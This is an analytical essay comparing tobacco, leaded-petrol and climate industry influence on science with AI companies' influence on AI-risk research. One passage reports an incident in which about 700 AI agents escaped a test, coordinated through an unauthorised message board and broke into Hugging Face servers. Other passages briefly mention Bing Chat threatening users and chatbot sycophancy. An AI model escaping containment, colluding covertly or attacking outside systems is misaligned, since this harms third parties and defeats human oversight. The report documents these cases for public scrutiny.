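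Poole conjectures that this oversight delayed a consensus on heart disease, which the Surgeon General did not unequivocally attribute to smoking until 1979. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is very small, and Poole offers no direct evidence that anyone would have changed their mind. But the conjecture illustrates how people who were right about lung cancer, and had no stake in cigarettes, could also delay a consensus.

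### Britain had less public relations but was still slow

British cigarette makers responded differently from the American companies. Imperial Tobacco, the largest, had worked closely with the government during the Second World War. According to Berridge, its board was astonished by Doll and Hill's findings and saw its job as working with the government to make a cleaner product. The manufacturers offered the government £250,000 over seven years for research, and the government passed the money to the Medical Research Council. Clarence Cook Little, of the American companies' research committee, visited in 1956 and reported that the British manufacturers had no idea which projects they had paid for.

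Regulation was slow anyway. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, and warnings appeared on packets in 1971. In the United States, warnings appeared in 1966, and cigarette advertising on television and radio ended in 1971.

Tax revenue was one reason for the delay. Tobacco supplied 16% of the British government's central revenue in 1950. In April 1956 Harold Macmillan, then finance minister, wrote in his diary that if people really thought smoking would give them lung cancer, "it's the end of the Budget". A month earlier, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Health had assured the Treasury that the best policy was to keep the subject as quiet as possible.

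Ministers were even more nervous about air pollution. In 1957 the Medical Research Council planned to announce that smoking caused lung cancer and that pollution might account for up to 30% of cases. A cabinet committee asked the council to reconsider, and the published version left out the figure. The government's pressure on the council thus made smoking look more important relative to pollution.

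Officials also had doubts about epidemiology. The chief medical officer wanted evidence that was not "purely statistical", and one of his colleagues cited a report by Imperial's statistician. Those doubts mattered less by 1962, when the government told manufacturers that it accepted the Royal College of Physicians' scientific case. Surveys had found that most people knew about the link with lung cancer. The health minister, Enoch Powell, had written that health education without a tax rise was "merely humbug", but a few months later officials rejected higher tobacco taxes because they would hurt the poor, raise the cost of living and damage tobacco-growing countries such as Rhodesia.

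Both parties worried about losing votes. In 1968 Labour's Richard Crossman blocked a bill to ban the coupons that came with cigarettes, because he thought the ban would be intensely unpopular before an election.

Britain is an imperfect comparison because American claims also reached it, and Imperial's closeness to the government could have slowed policy without any advertising. But the British files make it hard to believe that American governments would have acted promptly if the companies had stayed silent. They also show that ministers delayed even after they had accepted the science, so more evidence would not have ended that delay.

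### What citations show

Historians who disagree about when a controversy ended usually rely on their own reading of the papers. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to avoid this in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* by looking only at which papers cite which. Researchers in a divided field tend to form communities that mostly cite their own members. As they reach a consensus, those divisions account for less of the citation network's overall structure.

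The measure, called modularity, is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected if researchers cited papers at random. In a literature with two camps of equal size, the random share is half. If 90% of citations stay within their own camp, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40. If 55% do, it is 0.05, and the camps hardly matter. Shwed and Bearman tested the method on claims that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. The coffee case is a useful check because researchers ended up agreeing that a suspected harm was absent.

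*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes different patterns for smoking and climate research. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical, returning to the same questions, while climate research moved in a spiral, in which recent answers quickly led to new questions. This fits the view that climate scientists were making progress, whatever the public heard.

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected that the method treats a citation that attacks a paper like one that supports it. Shwed and Bearman replied that telling them apart would require expert judgment, which they had designed the method to avoid. The objection still matters, because two camps that constantly attack each other's papers could look united. Even a perfect measure of division would not show who caused it. The cyclical pattern of the 1950s could reflect industry-funded papers, honest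 doubts like Fisher's, or both.

A summary of Shwed's research project on the grants database Grantome describes surprisingly high levels of disagreement over smoking and cancer in the 1970s, years after the Surgeon General's report. He traced the disagreement to scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette. Shwed (2015) also argues in *Robust Science* that this collaboration between scientists and the industry led researchers toward discovering the harm of passive smoking.

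The companies did not intend this, and they spent the next two decades disputing the result. So industry money may have led to the finding sooner, but industry campaigns then delayed its acceptance. Nobody has estimated which effect was larger.

### The three cases compared

The periods below include time that would have passed even without interference, so they are not estimates of the delay that industry caused.

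| Case and interval | Length | Evidence that industry lengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer: scientific consensus | 7 to 14 years, from 1950 to 1957 or 1964 | Weak, because independent scientists had serious doubts |
| Smoking: perceived consensus | Millions of Americans still did not know the risks in the 1980s, according to Proctor | Moderate: the companies' aim is clear, but the size of the effect is not |
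| Smoking: action | 7 years from the 1964 report to the end of US broadcast advertising, and longer for other measures | Moderate, because Britain was slow too |
| Leaded petrol: scientific consensus on low doses | More than 50 years, from 1926 to some time after 1979 | Strong, because the industry paid for most of the research |
| Leaded petrol: perceived consensus | Little or no gap | Weak, because officials mostly believed what researchers believed |
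| Leaded petrol: action | 47 years, from 1926 to the first US order to reduce lead | Strong, though car design helped to end it |
| Climate: scientific consensus | About 5 to 11 years, from the IPCC's 1990 report to those of 1995 and 2001 | Weak, because agreement came about when Exxon's scientists expected |
| Climate: perceived consensus | At least 25 years so far | Moderate, because politics and news coverage also mattered |
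| Climate: action | Unfinished | Moderate at most, because replacing fossil fuels is expensive |

Lead is the only case with strong evidence that companies delayed the scientific consensus itself. Some of that delay was technical, because researchers needed Clair Patterson's clean laboratory to measure natural levels of lead. But Needleman's study of children's teeth came 36 years after Randolph Byers's 1943 report on lead-poisoned children. It's reasonable to think that a few independently funded laboratories would have closed much of that gap.

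The tobacco and oil companies spent far more on persuasion than AI companies have, but they had less control over the research. Their campaigns probably did more to confuse the public and officials than to slow agreement among researchers. Secondhand smoke is a partial exception, because the relative risks were small enough for industry-funded studies and reviews to prolong the scientific dispute.

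### Can anyone tell manufactured doubt from honest dissent?

Fisher and the tobacco companies used some of the same arguments, so an argument alone doesn't show whether the doubt is honest or manufactured. Knowing people's motives would settle the question, but these rarely become public until a court releases internal documents.

In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a test that does not depend on motives. They hold that dissent damages science if four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it guards against needless costs to producers at the expense of public safety, and the risk of those costs and the risk to safety fall mostly on different people.

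Philip Morris's proposal to give little weight to relative risks below 2 meets all four criteria. It would have led officials to dismiss evidence of a deadly harm, it was not an accepted rule of epidemiology, and it put cigarette sales ahead of nonsmokers' health.

Fisher seems harder to blame for the delay, because he defended the strictest accepted standard of evidence, the randomised experiment, when Doll and Hill were using methods that many doctors had never seen. But a company can exploit the same standard, as Little did by demanding experimental proof.

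In works including *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to such tests on the grounds that scientists often disagree about the standards themselves. People also disagree about how to weigh a company's losses against a risk to the public. A test that depends on either question may just give the majority a way to dismiss its critics. De Melo-Martín and Intemann add that attacking dissenters can discourage useful criticism, and that disputes over policy often come from conflicting values. The British cabinet's reluctance to raise tobacco taxes after accepting the science is an example.

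The worry about discouraging research has some support. At a conference in 2002, European epidemiologists told Berridge that it was almost impossible to study air pollution and lung cancer, because people would see the work as undermining the case against smoking. IARC classified outdoor air pollution as a cause of lung cancer in 2013. In *Silencing science*, Ungar and Bray (2005) examined online responses to a study in the *British Medical Journal* which concluded that secondhand smoke was less dangerous than most researchers believed. They use "silencing" to mean attempts to keep such claims from being published or circulated. The study's tobacco funding justified checking it closely, but not suppressing it.

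No test can identify honest disagreement in every case, but a critic's conduct over several years is better evidence than any single argument. Fisher named two studies he wanted, one on inhaling and one on genetics, explained what each result would mean, and looked for data. The companies' research committee demanded proof but declined to sponsor the kinds of study that could have provided it. Fisher's record is mixed, though, because he did not answer Cornfield's reply. Repeating Fisher's argument in 1970 without naming a trait that met Cornfield's condition would have been much less defensible than making it in 1957.

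### When a funding source counts as evidence

Readers don't need to know who paid for an argument if they can check every step of it, as they could with Fisher's argument about genes. But most research requires some trust, because readers can't see discarded analyses or unpublished studies. Knowing who funded the research gives them some evidence about what they are missing.

The Council for Tobacco Research paid George Saiger, a statistician at Columbia University, "to seek to reduce the correlation of smoking and diseases" by adding other variables to the analysis (Gelman 2012). Adding variables is a normal way to look for confounding. But a researcher who is paid to make a correlation smaller has a reason to stop once it has shrunk, so a smaller correlation from such a project is weak evidence.

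To calculate the discount, a reader needs to know how often each kind of laboratory reports each result. Suppose an independent laboratory reports no harm 90% of the time when a product is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous. A company laboratory reports no harm 99% of the time when the product is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. The reader initially thinks the product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

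| Report | Chance the product is dangerous, if the laboratory is independent | Chance the product is dangerous, if the company runs it |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 25% | 45% |
| Harm | 88% | 95% |

A company's reassuring report about its own product barely changes the reader's mind, because the company would probably have issued one even if the product were harmful. A report of harm is more convincing from the company than from an independent laboratory. This is why historians give so much weight to internal memos in which tobacco scientists accepted the link between smoking and cancer.

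The last result depends on the company losing money when it reports harm. If it could profit from announcing a danger, perhaps because it also sold the remedy, it would report harm more often when there was none, and its reports of harm would deserve less trust.

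## How far does research on AI risks depend on AI companies?

In the three historical cases, companies delayed a scientific consensus most clearly where they controlled the research, as the lead industry did through Kehoe's laboratory. AI companies control some kinds of evidence about their products almost completely and other kinds much less. The risks range from false medical advice and addictive chatbots to systems that escape human control, and researchers need different evidence for each.

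### Models, data and computing power

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, which requires expensive computers. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

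Outsiders can still do a lot. Anyone can pay to put questions to most commercial models, and some developers let others download and modify their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A university group can therefore test for itself whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions. But Chesterman and Loy point out that a company may release the weights and keep the training data private, which makes it hard for anyone else to work out where a behaviour came from.

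Outsiders know much less than AI companies do about what happens when millions of people use a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies have: logs of conversations with users, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Academics who work with a company usually get limited access and need its approval to publish. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, a researcher would need months of conversation logs or would have to recruit teenagers and follow them independently.

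### Who pays for AI research

The best-known comparison with tobacco is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), whose title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's covert effort to recruit European scientists. The paper argues that technology companies, like cigarette makers in 1954, began paying for research on the harms of their products when their reputations were falling. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded which computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 large technology companies.

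| Professors whose funding is known | Direct research funding or awards | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The often-quoted 97% is based on 33 professors and counts even an internship or a doctoral fellowship from decades ago as a tie. It excludes 16 professors whose funding was unknown, and would fall to 65% if none of them had a tie. The middle row is more relevant to the comparison with tobacco because it shows that professors who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors. These counts therefore give no sign that companies were singling out their potential critics.

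Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intended to influence anyone, since no archive like the tobacco companies' exists to show it. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. Google itself has used their argument about funding, dismissing criticism from a campaign group on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, had paid for it.

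A larger and newer count gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. It averaged 10% over the last five years of the data, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers.

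This count includes only grants that researchers chose to acknowledge, so it misses much of the work that companies do with their own staff. It also stops in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The industry-funded papers were disproportionately influential, with 12% reaching a high citation threshold, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This may simply be because companies are good at choosing strong researchers.

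### Which risks company researchers write about

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it according to how many authors each institution had.

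By this measure, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies published 1,527, but the companies' papers received more citations, 119,845 compared with 78,858. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety work focused on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Research on bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race, came mostly from universities.

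Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once people use a product. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The gap is small overall but varies a lot by subject. The shares below come from dividing their counts by each group's total.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
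| Persuasion, flattery and addictive use | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |

Relative to their output, company researchers wrote about errors twice as often as academics did and about misinformation a third as often. That fits commercial incentives reasonably well, since customers complain about a chatbot that invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But both groups neglected persuasion and addictive use to about the same degree, so company money can't be the whole explanation for that gap. None of the papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

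The search misses any paper that uses different words. The collection also leaves out system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which often include tests for dangerous behaviour. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies.

They attribute the pattern partly to commercial pressure and partly to a common belief among company researchers that the greatest danger is a model acting on its own. If they're right, the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because the cigarette makers' research committee avoided the most damaging question about its product, while AI companies publish heavily on some of the most alarming questions about theirs.

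### Social media, the nearest measured field

Nobody has traced AI risk researchers' ties to industry as thoroughly as *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traced those of social media researchers. The team gathered 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for years in which each author was funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or collaborated with the companies' staff, and they confirmed every funding and employment tie from a second source.

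They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period that the journal's competing-interest rules cover, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. An article counted if any of its authors had such a tie, even to a company whose platform the article did not discuss.

| Tie to one of the four companies | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| An author works for industry | 8% |
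| Authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie is identifiable somewhere in the article | 20% |
| An author has a disclosable tie | 49% |
| An author or editor has a disclosable tie | 66% |
| An author, editor or reviewer has one (estimate) | 80% |

Fewer than half of the ties therefore appeared in the articles themselves. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one tie.

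Only 21% of the authors had company ties, but 49% of the articles had at least one such author because most articles have several authors. If ties were spread at random, a team of four would include at least one author with a tie 61% of the time (1 − 0.79⁴). In fact, a few people held most of the ties. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and those who had published six or more of the articles almost always had a tie.

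Academics with industry ties also help to decide what gets published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable industry tie. None of the articles mentioned these ties. Editors with industry ties handled papers by their own recent co-authors 11% of the time, which no independent editor did.

Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had recent ties. If anonymous reviewers have ties at the same rate, the chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Applying that to the 101 articles with no known author or editor tie brings the total share of articles with a tie to about 83%, close to the published estimate of 80%. Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical, so this is the least certain figure in the table.

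These figures may be too low. Only 14% of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs appeared in public records, so the search must have missed many ties between authors and companies. The figures may also be too high, because the most common tie was collaboration, and it's debatable whether having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee gives someone a stake in the reputation of social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues declare ties of their own, including Microsoft funding for a research centre that two of them belong to.

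They also grouped the articles into five clusters by how many references the articles shared, and found that ties to the companies varied by subject. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, but unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This looks like distraction research, because studying why people share misinformation directs attention to users' mistakes, while studying how the platforms work directs it to the companies' designs. But the data cannot show whether the companies changed what researchers study or just supported people who already preferred the convenient subject.

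### Would the same be true of AI?

AI research shares some conditions with social media research. Google, Meta and Microsoft all develop AI, and AI researchers also need data that only the companies have. If conference reviewers and journal editors in AI have as many industry ties as those in social media research, the declarations of interest in published AI papers will be just as poor a guide to industry influence.

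Social media researchers often can't run an experiment without the platform's cooperation, whereas AI researchers can test a model on their own. Many leading AI safety specialists also work openly for the companies, so their papers name their employer. This makes hidden ties a smaller problem, but a shortage of people without ties may be a bigger one.

The 49% for social media covers several years of every author's career, while the 10% that Gnewuch and Ruas found for AI covers only the funding acknowledged in a single paper, so the difference doesn't show that AI research is more independent. The closest equivalent in the social media study is the 20% of articles with an identifiable tie, though that figure also includes employment.

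### Research that companies withheld or shaped

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked internal studies of its platforms' effects, including Instagram's harm to some teenagers' mental health. The company replied that press reports had mischaracterised the research. In 2025 four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support an allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual reality headsets. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the claims that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data about children using the headsets.

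Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. This defence has some merit, because American law restricts collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. But the advice had the same effect as the Brown & Williamson lawyer's instruction to stop producing information, because evidence that is never gathered cannot be found later.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also show how a company's published research can make it look better. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results that chance would produce up to 10% of the time. When they and outside academics studied the 2020 US election, they used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that chance would produce 1.5% of the time. The correction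 raised that probability to 7.6%, so they reported no significant effect. The stricter test was right for a study with many outcomes, but under the rule used for well-being, the same result would have counted as evidence that Facebook changes votes.

The earliest prominent dispute about AI research concerned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her, while the company said she resigned. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents from the same period in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams before writing on certain subjects.

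Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which drew on reporting by *Wired*, cites anonymous sources who said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political damage.

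OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but that, as the leading developer of AI, it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". Neither article identifies a study that OpenAI withheld, so the allegation relies on the impressions of former employees and on anonymous sources.

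OpenAI has since published on the same subject. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (April 2026) classified 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they were likely to face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. Its publication makes a ban on the topic unlikely. However, it appeared under the heading "Global Affairs" and stressed that early evidence does not show a simple pattern of job losses. The analysis may be sound, but it doesn't show whether the company would have published a bleaker result.

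Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a milder version of Cunningham's complaint in October 2024. Brundage said it was hard to publish on every topic Brundage thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and its publications were reviewed from so many angles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding Brundage's team, which worked on readiness for more powerful AI, and moving its staff elsewhere. About half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by that August.

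### Bad news from the companies, and outside investigators

AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them, whereas the cigarette companies never volunteered anything similar about cancer. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic reported in 2025 that people had used its Claude models to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run networks of fake accounts for political influence. Company researchers have also published on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

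In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announcement alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's candour, because an incident with an outside victim is hard to keep quiet. OpenAI also decided to let outsiders investigate, which is stronger evidence.

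OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack.

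OpenAI had also published its own technical report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that it mostly confirmed what people already knew, and thought METR's report was far more revealing. If that's fair, three visitors learned or disclosed things in under a week that OpenAI had left out of its report.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests leading companies' models, some before release. Nobody outside the lead industry had this kind of access to Kehoe's laboratory. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI had invited it, and a dispute soon followed. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company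 as saying the researchers had broken its rules. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company had given his communication with METR as the reason, and that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers said they feared the episode had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues who don't know what they could be dismissed for may tell the next investigators less.

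### Has anyone measured a funding effect?

No published study appears to have measured whether researchers with company money reach different conclusions about AI risk from researchers without it. The counts of grants, authors and subjects show only where companies could have influence. Even for social media, Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured only a tilt in which subjects were studied and left bias in the findings to future work.

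A study comparing the conclusions of company and independent papers would need many papers on the same question. Suppose that 60% of independent papers judged a certain risk to be serious, compared with 45% of company papers. Researchers would need about 170 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Strauss and colleagues' collection includes 383 safety papers with company authors, but these cover many questions, and a paper on how to make a model more truthful may reach no conclusion about risk.

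It's also unclear which conclusion would suit the funder. A cigarette company always benefited from findings that smoking was safe, whereas an AI company might benefit from findings that AI is dangerous as well as from findings that it is safe. A study could find no average difference because some companies' funding shifted conclusions one way and some the other.

A more promising approach would copy Oostrom's comparison of drug trials, in which rival sponsors tested the same drugs. Researchers could compare a developer's tests of an AI model for a particular danger with an outside body's tests of the same model for that danger. If developers consistently reported less danger, differences between models could not explain it. But the comparison would cover only models that companies had let outsiders test, and a company with something to hide would be the least likely to allow this.

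## Do AI companies gain more from denying the risks or from announcing them?

Leaders of AI companies often promise enormous benefits and warn of serious dangers at the same time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, and that companies must slow its development because of its serious risks.

Some observers expect AI companies to deny and delay as the tobacco and oil companies did. Others think the companies' warnings about AI are a tactic, meant to impress customers, distract critics or shape the law. Still others think the people giving the warnings believe them. More than one of these views could be right, since companies differ and a single company may be frank about some risks and evasive about others.

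### Is the old pattern returning?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the comparison with tobacco and oil early on. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that AI researchers and executives have a clear conflict of interest, because their careers and shares depend on unobstructed development. He borrows Seth Baum's (2018) distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose.

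Yampolskiy describes AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, but he finds that consensus mostly among AI safety researchers and discounts most other AI researchers as the "wrong experts". People who chose a field because they were worried about a risk will naturally agree that the risk exists, so their agreement is weak evidence of a scientific consensus. He concedes that the evidence about superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, because nobody can test a system that does not exist.

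A later version of the argument doesn't depend on a scientific consensus. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises people who want governments to wait for better evidence before regulating AI. Its main example is the opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

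Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also prefer to study effects that are easy to measure, so they know more about whether a chatbot uses a slur than about how chatbots change a society. And a clean record can't rule out a first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

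They conclude that a government that demands evidence before requiring any disclosure may never get that evidence. They accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI, but they also see it as a reason to move quickly on rules that only require developers to record and report what they are doing. This argument holds whatever the companies' motives are.

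Their comparison with tobacco and climate is weaker. They printed three quotations with the subject removed and invited readers to guess which was about AI. A doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Lofgren's group, writing about AI, complained about "hypothetical risks". The physicist Fred Singer, writing about climate in 1990, thought the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

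The resemblance is striking, but Ronald Fisher also sounded like the tobacco companies, and people have said the same things about suspected harms that turned out not to exist. Someone who had asked for more evidence before restricting coffee as a cause of cancer would have been right. If people ask for more evidence equally often about real and imaginary harms, we can't tell from the request whether the harms of AI are real. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

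They found a more concrete problem in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. The article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. Bommasani's group later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were, which readers of an article about regulation needed to know.

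Bommasani and colleagues' proposals were more moderate than the phrase "evidence-based" might suggest. They wanted a high standard of proof for "highly committal" policies, but also called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues find these proposals too vague about what regulators should do. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how soon and how firmly governments should require reporting. Casper and colleagues also thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them, which makes this look like an ordinary academic dispute.

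Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, whom the paper also quotes, disagree with it more deeply. They think estimates of the probability that a future human-level AI will cause a catastrophe are meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species.

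By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had started a research organisation with Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the technology does. They want many defences against AI risks and consider the most neglected to be resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also plan to gather evidence on whether AI systems will soon improve themselves.

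They criticise AI company chiefs for expecting superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and the evidence they plan to gather could prove them wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the industry's allies.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence that the old pattern is returning. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 as hard as they could, although the bill would have imposed only basic documentation and review on the largest companies and a narrow class of models. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

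That count doesn't show how much the companies spent or what they asked for. Some wanted rules. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53, a later California law on safety reporting, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. The industry also spends money on politics, and in *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) quotes Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who wants his party to campaign against it.

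### Could the warnings be a tactic?

A warning might work as advertising, because an AI that sounds capable of killing everyone also sounds capable of doing office work. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest thinks AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell their products. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, points to the tobacco and petrochemical industries, and to the AI industry's funding of academics. She also quotes a 1987 observation that the media often present computers as a "mechanical brain". On this view, a warning about superintelligence repeats the sales pitch, because it presupposes that the product is intelligent.

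Guest's evidence shows that the companies have a motive and an opportunity to mislead, but not that any particular warning is false. The timing of the warnings is also inconclusive. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, about two months after Amodei's first essay and less than two weeks before his second. The essays may have made the company look powerful to investors, but investors also learned from them that its chief executive wanted the government to be able to block its products.

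Another suspicion is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. This would resemble distraction research, except that the company would point to another harm of the same product. So far the distraction has not worked very well in American politics. Murphy wants Democrats to campaign on jobs, data centres and children, and Curi cites a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society.

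The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accused Anthropic in 2025 of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He repeated the charge in November 2026, when Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits. Sacks argued that these impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small companies can't, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

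The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that this might happen even without a plot, because a few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the people who pay for it each lose too little to organise against it. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the companies. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) objects only to the word "capture", because he thinks big business created the rules in the first place. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for making the industry more concentrated and less transparent.

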